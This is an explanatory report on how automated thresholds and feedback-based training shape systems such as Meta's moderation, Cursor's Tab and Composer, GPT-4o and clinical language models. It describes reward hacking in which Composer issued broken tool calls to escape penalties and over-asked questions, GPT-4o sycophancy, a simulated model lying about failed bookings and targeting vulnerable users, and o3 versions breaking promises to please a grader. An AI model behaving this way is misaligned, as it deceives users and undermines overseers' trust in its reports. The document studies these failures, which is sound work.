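Even a perfect prevalence figure would not measure sensitivity. If users post twice as much violent content and the software catches the same share as before, prevalence doubles even though the software is no worse. To distinguish a change in posting from a change in sensitivity, Meta would also need to estimate how much violating content users posted, including what it removed before anyone saw it.

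### The dispute over harm

Meta presents the results as a large reduction in wrongful removals with little change in harm. However, in its early figures, the 50% and 75% reductions in mistakes are for the US, while prevalence covers views worldwide. If the US accounted for a tenth of all views and prevalence there doubled from 0.06% to 0.12%, the worldwide figure would rise only to 0.066%.

A worldwide average could also hide harm in other countries. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, raised this concern in its April 2025 statement, *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and published nothing about whether it had first checked how they would affect human rights. It asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially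 those in armed conflict or another crisis.

SMEX (2025), a civil society group, objects that prevalence figures from before and after January 2025 aren't comparable, because Meta also changed what counts as a violation. This objection is strong for hate speech. Views of posts that Meta used to prohibit but now permits no longer count towards prevalence, so the figure can stay level while users see more of the same material. The objection is weaker for violent content, since the reported rule changes mainly concerned topics such as immigration and gender.

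SMEX also argues, mistakenly, that prevalence estimates will leave out violations because Meta's systems now detect fewer of them. Reviewers label the sampled views whether or not the systems detected anything.

The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, which press reports say included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. But EFF condemned Meta's looser rules on anti-LGBTQ+ speech. These positions are consistent because a company can require more certainty before removing a post without changing which posts it prohibits.

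The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the changes. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026).

The total number of comments in the study also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) attributes this rise to Meta's promotion of political content. Relative to the number of comments, abuse rose from about 11 to 14 per 1,000, a much smaller increase than in the total number of abusive comments. Threats per comment rose by about two thirds, while bullying stayed at about 7 per 1,000. The totals matter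 most to the politicians who receive the threats, but the rates are better evidence of whether Meta's filters were catching a smaller share of abuse. The researchers classified the comments with language models that were about 79% accurate.

Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Meta's claim and the reported spike in threats could both be correct. A few thousand extra threats against 100 people would barely change an average over all views on Facebook, so prevalence is a poor measure of harm concentrated on a small group.

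The greater reliance on user reports is another weak point. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026) describes a test by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. Its researchers used Instagram's ordinary user reporting system to report 253 accounts and posts, and Instagram removed 19. In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The researchers chose the items themselves, so some may not have broken Meta's rules, but the result suggests that user reports may not replace the detection Meta switched off.

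### How much the thresholds explain

The clearest evidence that the changes increased harm is the rise in violent content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes, although it had reason to prefer another explanation. It then took steps to counter the rise, including better guidance for enforcement. But the efforts to reduce mistakes also included switching off some systems and adding layers of review, so the rise can't be attributed to the higher thresholds alone.

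The much larger figure in the third quarter is weaker evidence, because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A year earlier, before the new thresholds, a similar change had raised measured violent content, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). The figures for 2026 may not be fully comparable either, because Meta had said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

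The effect on hate speech is even harder to isolate. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* covers testimony by Meta's director of content policy to an Australian inquiry in July 2026. Removals fell 79% both because Meta now allows some posts it used to remove and because it no longer finds some posts that are still prohibited.

Meta could measure a threshold's effect much more directly. If its software still scores the posts it no longer removes, the company can randomly sample those that score between the old threshold and the new one. Reviewers could count how many break the rules, and the company could total the views of those that do. That would show how many wrongful removals the higher threshold prevented and how many extra views of harmful content it allowed, with both figures based on the same rules and reviewers. UCSF made a similar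 calculation for its oxygen alarms.

Meta is changing the system again and plans to send more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). Dobler's *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (November 2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that AI moderation was wrongly removing content. The latest precision figures stop at the end of June, so they can't show whether wrongful removals have increased since then.

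## Language models trained on users' reactions: Cursor and GPT-4o

Meta has reviewers judge whether its software was right to remove a post. A company that runs a language model can collect judgements for free from users, who accept the model's answers, edit them, complain about them or click a thumbs-up. Training on these reactions can make the model more useful, but it can also teach the model to produce whatever users react well to, including flattery and false reports of success.

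### Turning reactions into a reward

Developers usually train on reactions through reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the developers assign it a number called a reward signal, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The reward can come from a click or from software that interprets what the user did next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists several methods developers have tried, including using programs to classify the attitude in a user's next message, measuring the length of the user's reply, and collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks or written comments.

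Developers can learn more from a follow-up message such as "that broke the login page" than from a click, because the message identifies the fault. But many follow-ups are unrelated to the previous answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training on follow-ups in which unrelated messages contribute almost no signal.

Silence is harder to interpret, because users can like an answer without copying it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying as two events, in which the user likes the answer and then also copies it. Suppose 80% of users like some advice about a family quarrel, but only 5% of those copy it, for a copy rate of 4%. Another 40% like a block of code, and half of those copy it, for a copy rate of 20%. A reward based on copying would favour the code, even though fewer users liked it.

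### Cursor Tab and the 25% rule

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Because a wrong suggestion interrupts the person typing, Cursor trained the model to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail, as Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

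In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, so showing it beats showing nothing only when *p* is above 25%. For example, the model gains an average of 5 points over 100 suggestions if each has a 30% chance of acceptance, and loses 5 if each has a 20% chance.

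The same reasoning works for any rewards. Suppose a success earns *g*, a failure costs *c*, and the alternative to acting earns *r*. Acting is better when *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *r*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* + *r*) / (*g* + *c*).

When *r* is 0, this is the cost rule for decision thresholds, with *g* in place of the cost of a miss. Cursor can set any threshold *t* by rewarding an accepted suggestion with 1 − *t* and a rejected one with −*t*. The model acts less often as *r*, the reward for the alternative, increases.

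GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for the same purpose. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that a small model scored each Copilot suggestion on 11 features and dropped those scoring below 15%. If that score estimated the chance of acceptance, as Cursor guesses, Copilot's threshold meant that one accepted suggestion made up for 5.7 rejected ones. With a 25% threshold, one accepted suggestion makes up for three. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code to suggest more, so the 25% figure is an illustration, not a published setting.

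To learn which choices pay, the model makes them partly at random. The direction of each update is the average of

∇ log π(*a*|*s*) · *R*(*s*, *a*),

where π(*a*|*s*) is the model's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward that followed. In effect, training raises the probability of each action it sampled in proportion to the reward. The average has to cover actions by the current model, so after every update Cursor releases the new version and collects fresh reactions. Jain puts the whole cycle at 1.5 to 2 hours.

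The randomness also reduces the problem of selective labels. As long as the model occasionally shows suggestions it would normally withhold, Cursor learns whether programmers accept them, much as it would from an audit sample. This sample shrinks as training makes the model's choices more predictable.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers were doing similar work in both periods, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions. A higher threshold alone would probably not have achieved this, since a similar cut in alerts in the four-group example also lost 7% of the dangerous cases. Tab had no comparable loss of accepted suggestions, which suggests that the model also got better at predicting what programmers wanted.

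Tab's errors usually do little harm, since a missing suggestion means a few extra seconds of typing. But acceptance is only a proxy for good code, because a suggestion with a hidden bug gets the same reward of 0.75 as a correct one if the programmer accepts it.

### Composer's two exploits

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a whole task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended Tab's training method to Composer, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real use, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version on a set of tasks and releases it only if performance has not declined significantly.

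Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and Composer responded 10.3% faster. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than an accepted suggestion, because the programmer has had time to run it. But the gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The edit and follow-up measures also come from the same kind of user response that Cursor trains on, so they are weak evidence of qualities users seldom check, such as security.

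The training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in a way its developers did not intend.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions that Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

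This can happen without the model planning anything. Suppose that on a very hard task, the model makes a valid attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most valid attempts fail, and each failure makes valid attempts less likely. Broken calls are discarded, so training never discourages them and their share grows. Discarding them had created selective labels in the training data, because the model's own output determined which failures counted. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company first noticed it.

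In the second exploit, Composer learned to respond to risky tasks by asking the user clarifying questions instead of making edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write.

The threshold formula shows why. If the reward is 1 for a good edit, −2 for a bad edit and 0 for a question, editing has a higher expected reward than asking only when the chance of a good edit is above two thirds. Tab also gets zero for showing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back, whereas a Composer user has asked for an edit. Cursor does want Composer to ask what an ambiguous request means, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

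Cursor noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise it. The company did not publish the new formula. One possible correction is to penalise questions. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 for asking would lower the threshold for editing from 67% to 50%. Too large a penalty for asking would bring back the rash edits that the original penalty was meant to prevent.

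Cursor could not have detected either exploit from average reward, because both avoided low rewards. It needed a separate measure of Composer's behavior, such as how often the model edited code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but its tests did not reveal it before release. The company rolled out an update on 24–25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

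OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it. In this constructed example, training combines a primary score and a thumbs score, using weights that add up to 1.

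| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with 0.2 on thumbs | Total with 0.4 on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank answer always has the higher primary score. But once the weight on thumbs passes one third, the flattering answer has the higher total and training starts to favour it. A small change in weight near that point can therefore change the model's behaviour greatly.

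The example also shows how several changes can each pass their tests but fail when combined. Suppose the weight on thumbs starts at 0.1 and three changes each effectively add 0.1. Any one of them leaves the frank answer ahead, but all three raise the weight to 0.4, and the frank answer no longer leads. OpenAI reports that each of its changes, which involved user feedback, memory and fresher data among other things, had looked beneficial on its own.

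Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge how it behaves, felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose the favourable test results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

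The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the update had trained the model to get more favorable clicks. If users reward flattery, that preference biases both the training and the test. More participants would have made the result more precise without removing the bias.

Press accounts describe a sharper internal disagreement. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. According to The Decoder, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, that team found it too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned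 about tone and style. In both accounts, people noticed a problem that the metrics did not show.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

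### How much OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI could establish from its own records that the update included the new reward, that the tests looked good, that no release test covered sycophancy, and that the company launched despite the testers' doubts. It is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It says the added user feedback likely amplified the effect. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

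The model became more agreeable after the update that added the thumbs reward. The reward is a plausible cause because it favoured agreeable answers, but the same update changed other things too. OpenAI could measure the reward's contribution by training the same model with and without it, leaving everything else unchanged, but the company's account includes no such experiment.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with advice that pleases users at first but disappoints them later, but it is a less convincing remedy for flattery they continue to enjoy. HH reportedly brought users back more often. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimates that about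 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day.

OpenAI's changes to its release process address the fault more directly. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This makes acceptable behaviour a safety constraint, so higher user approval can't make up for bad behaviour.

### Experiments with the weight on approval

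*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live experiment that isolated the effect of a reward's weight. The researchers trained three versions of a chat model, giving no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight to a reward for predicted "Love" reactions from users. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version handled at least a million prompts. Versions with more weight received more Love reactions, but the most heavily weighted one also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

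That experiment shows that giving weight to users' approval can change a model's behaviour with real users in unwanted ways, although ending a chat too early is a mild fault. Researchers had already produced far more harmful behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had other language models play the users and rate its answers, trained it on the ratings and repeated the process.

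In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful examples out of the training data, the model stopped learning to lie about bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage users from making the trip, which is harder to recognise as deception.

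In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging it. The model still learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

Such a small group is enough if the model can treat it differently. If a model has to treat everyone alike, a harmful answer raises its average reward only when the gain from each of the 2% is more than 49 times the loss from each of the 98%. If the model can distinguish the groups, it can give the harmful answer only to the 2%, so any gain from them raises the average. Williams and colleagues gave the model background on each user, including traits that suggested gullibility, but the result also held without an explicit statement that the user was gullible.

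Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The examples did improve the test scores, which could have given developers false confidence.

The researchers simulated the users and built the misguided ratings into the simulation. The study therefore shows what training can do if some users rate answers this way, but not how many people do. The models are also old and small by current standards, although the effect appeared in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

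### Models that side with their grader

Training on rewards may also change how a model responds to the grader, the process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested whether each version would do what its grader would score highly when its developers wanted something else.

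The researchers trained two copies of a version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. The researchers used documents rather than simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might assume that the developers want the same thing.

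In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool it needs to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw the documents, so it was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The models' preference for the grader also grew during training on neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, while their preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

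Højmark and colleagues then ran the coding-style test on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. One, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another, based on Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

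The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tests were short coding tasks. The rise was weaker on some tests than others. Training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader, although the researchers examined several such explanations and found none that accounted for the trend.

The study also doesn't show that users' reactions cause this tendency, since it treated the grader as an automated process separate from users. When users' reactions supply the reward, a model with this tendency would aim for good reactions. That would keep it honest only about things users can see and care about.

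### When users notice harm and when they don't

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, while real users are "less forgiving" because they are trying to get something done. Each exploit therefore becomes a kind of bug report.

Cursor's experience with simulated tasks supports part of this argument. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*,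 reports that agents also searched a project's history for finished solutions. Such tricks are of little use in real work, because the code a user wants usually doesn't exist yet.

The clarifying questions are harder to reconcile with Cursor's argument. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a needless question can see at once that the work isn't done, yet the reward kept favouring questions until Cursor's staff changed it. Users may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance did not affect the reward enough to correct the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say, correctly, that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. When a model exploits the reward, however, the reward is failing to capture what users want.

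Users are an even weaker safeguard when they can't see what the model did, as in the simulated bookings, or can't judge the output they see. A programmer can tell whether a login page works but may not notice that it exposes passwords. An edit with an unnoticed flaw like this stays in the code and draws no complaint, so it looks like a success on both of Cursor's published measures.

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a security flaw in that edit is discovered six months later, Cursor could have released almost 900 more versions by then, all trained on rewards that counted the edit as good. Records of how people use Composer may also help train later models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the later model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering how developers and agents work together. Cursor expects agents to take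 on longer tasks, which would let users judge a finished result instead of a single edit but would also make feedback less frequent.

As with Meta's prevalence figures, an average can hide harm to a small group, even when its members give feedback. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That share of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 350,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them, and if all 70 switched from approving to disapproving, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Someone whose delusions the model has just confirmed might even click thumbs-up. People who never use the model, such as the customers whose passwords leak, give no feedback.

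Developers can look for some of these harms by having people other than the users audit a sample of outputs. Cursor, for example, could have security specialists inspect edits that programmers kept. If one edit in 1,000 contained a serious flaw, the specialists would need to inspect about 3,000 edits for a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw.

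## Clinical language models tuned on an automated grader's scores

Having specialists inspect a sample of outputs would work for medical text as well as for code, but language models write far more than clinicians can check, so teams that build clinical language models often use a second language model as a grader. The grader scores each note or answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness. Tuning the system on those scores can spread any error that the grader overlooks.

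### Why teams use a grader

Some medical software can learn from recorded outcomes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built from 1.4 million patient records that showed who had died or had complications. A model that writes up a doctor's visit has no such outcome to learn from. Many different notes would be acceptable, so someone has to compare each note with what was said during the visit.

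One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* puts the cost of expert review at $5 to $10 per answer. At that price, checking every note would cost at least $5 million a week.

On a narrow task, an automated grader's judgements can come close to those of clinicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* covers 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic surgical patients and an AI assistant. The grader's judgements matched physicians' on 93.1% of them, and it identified about 90% of the responses physicians considered wrong.

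Results on German hospital documents were much worse. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that replacing the expert panel with a grader changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. When the graders checked letters to cancer patients for harmful errors, their sensitivity ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and its instructions.

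### How selection preserves an omission

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that an automated grader becomes part of the treatment once its scores determine which system prompt goes live or what a model learns. A team that tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is using the grader this way, even if it never set out to train on the scores. A grader used only to report scores doesn't change anyone's care.

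Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI scribe, software that drafts the doctor's note of a visit. A doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but the scribe leaves that instruction out of the note. The note still passes because the rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions.

Suppose the team compares two prompts on 1,000 visits in which the doctor gave such an instruction. The first prompt keeps the instruction in 950 notes and earns an average score of 82. The second writes shorter notes and keeps it in only 700, but scores 86 because the rubric rewards brevity. The team adopts the second prompt, and omissions rise from 50 to 300. Later prompts start from this one, and the scores give the team no reason to restore the doctor's instruction to the notes.

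Because the rubric rewards brevity, cutting any sentence it doesn't cover raises the score. Without that reward, selection would neither favour the omission nor prevent it. Adding a criterion for emergency instructions works only if the grader can detect that something is missing.

### Missing facts and unsafe answers

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested graders on 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair contained a sound note and a copy with one error, either a missing fact or added or altered content. The researchers measured how often a grader gave the faulty copy the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Eight grader designs achieved 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on missing facts.

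In practice, a grader has no sound copy of the note for comparison. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the sound notes, a difference that could be chance. Telling the designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict to check for completeness raised detection from about 10% to between 40% and 42%, but they then also flagged 32% of the sound notes. The instruction worked much like a lower decision threshold, adding alerts without making them much more accurate.

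Fox and colleagues suggest that an added error gives the grader a sentence to check against the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check. They had more success when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, this method would catch 37, miss 63 and wrongly flag 56 sound ones.

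The figures depend on the grader. A grader from a second model family caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, although it was also allowed to reason longer before answering. Graders from both families were much better at detecting added or altered content than missing facts.

Graders can also pass answers that explicitly give unsafe advice. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study by Gershon and colleagues of a pediatric decision-support system. The graders' ratings agreed with physicians' ratings on a graded safety scale, but when the only options were pass and fail, the graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe.

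A grader can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. Suppose clinicians judge 5 of 100 notes unsafe. If the grader passes all five and fails five safe notes, it agrees with clinicians on 90 notes but has zero sensitivity for unsafe ones.

Using several graders may not help if they make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four graders all judged 31 answers appropriate. The stricter of two clinicians agreed on 74% of those answers and the more lenient one on 84%.

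### Training on the scores

Training on a grader's scores gives a model repeated chances to exploit the grader's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, with rewards from either a weak grader or a strong one. Three leading models then checked the answers against the same rubric.

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the checkers' scores levelled off. All three checkers rejected a growing share of the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

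A stronger grader did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Even after training with the strong grader, graders that used the rubric favoured the trained model, while graders without a rubric favoured the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Part of the problem is how a rubric becomes a single number. The usual reward is a weighted sum,

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

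where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and meets four other criteria scores 0.5. An answer that never mentions an ambulance but meets seven easier criteria, such as a reminder to drink water, scores 0.7.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical questions with an automated grader's scores as the reward. Its score on the type of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one emergency, the model advised calling 911 only after 2,165 characters.

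The researchers could detect the bad incentive by editing the original model's answers, without training anything. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

Making the answers 42% shorter barely improved the score on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria helped more. An answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, so advice about drinking water couldn't make up for failing to recommend an ambulance when both were in the same group. The final version of the grading also withheld a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model.

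The untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what the rubrics required, so its higher score doesn't prove it would serve patients better. This test also relied on an automated grader, since a language model applied the physicians' criteria.

Training on a grader's scores can produce better answers. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed physicians' detailed criteria into 29 general ones and reported gains from training on them, though only on benchmarks. *ResidencyRL* (2026) has stronger evidence. Clinicians compared a trained model with its original version on 97 simulated cases, without knowing which was which, and favoured the trained model on every measure. For completeness of information gathering, 90.7% of ratings favoured it.

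### A better safety score with fewer correct diagnoses

Changing only the prompt can also raise a model's score from a grader while making the model less useful to patients. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that told four models to list the missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis when they had too little information. The share of answers the grader marked as unsafely overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, but on cases with enough information for a diagnosis, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%.

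| Model | Fall in overconfident answers (percentage points) | Fall in correct diagnoses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6 | 10 |

The prompt in effect raised the threshold for giving a diagnosis. Declining to diagnose counts as safe in the safety score even when the answer is clear, so a team that looked only at this score would adopt the prompt for Gemini, even though Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%.

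The measured safety gain also depended on the grader. With a second grader from another model family, the overall fall in overconfidence was 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. Two clinicians reviewed answers that only the first grader had marked unsafe, and they agreed with the second grader on all 46 they could judge. The diagnosis figures come from a different automated grader from these two, and Afrasyab calls them provisional until clinicians check them.

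### An independent test before release

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that a grader's scores should never be the only evidence for a change they guided. The team would compare the new version with the current one on cases not used in development. Clinicians who had no role in building the grader or choosing the new version would assess the results, without knowing which version wrote each note or how the grader had scored it.

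This blinding matters because an AI's output can influence experts. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

The team would decide in advance on its acceptance criteria, including any non-inferiority margin, and on which results after release would make it restore the old version, even if the grader's scores were still improving. It would check separately for harms and for failures in particular groups of patients. A small, easily reversed change might need only a blinded comparison and a monitored release, but a risky change that affects many patients would need a study in real care.

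In the chest-pain example, a test on 100 visits would probably reveal the second prompt's problem, because about 30 notes would lack the instruction instead of about 5. Ruling out a small decline takes many more notes. Suppose both versions omit the instruction in 5% of notes, and the margin allows the new one to be worse by 2 percentage points. Clinicians would need to check about 1,500 notes from each version for an 80% chance of showing that the new version is within the margin. At $5 to $10 a note, checking all 3,000 would cost $15,000 to $30,000.

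A company could afford this for a major release, but probably not for every change to a prompt. Clinicians can also disagree about what counts as an error. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement.

### Why withheld cases lose their independence

Because testing is expensive, teams are tempted to reuse the same withheld cases. Those cases are then no longer a fair test, just as an audit sample is no longer fair once an operator has used it to choose a threshold. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*: once a result leads the team to revise the model, the next version depends partly on the withheld cases, including their random quirks.

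Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on the same 100 withheld cases, and each prompt has an 80% chance of producing an acceptable note for each case. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 87% by luck. If the team also reads the failed notes and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the withheld cases become training data.

Fox and colleagues used software to try to improve a grader's prompt, but the apparent gain disappeared in further testing. The winning prompt was 5.2 percentage points better than the original at ranking note pairs on the 20 consultations used to accept or reject candidates, though this gain was not statistically significant. On 47 consultations not used in the search, it was 2.3 points worse.

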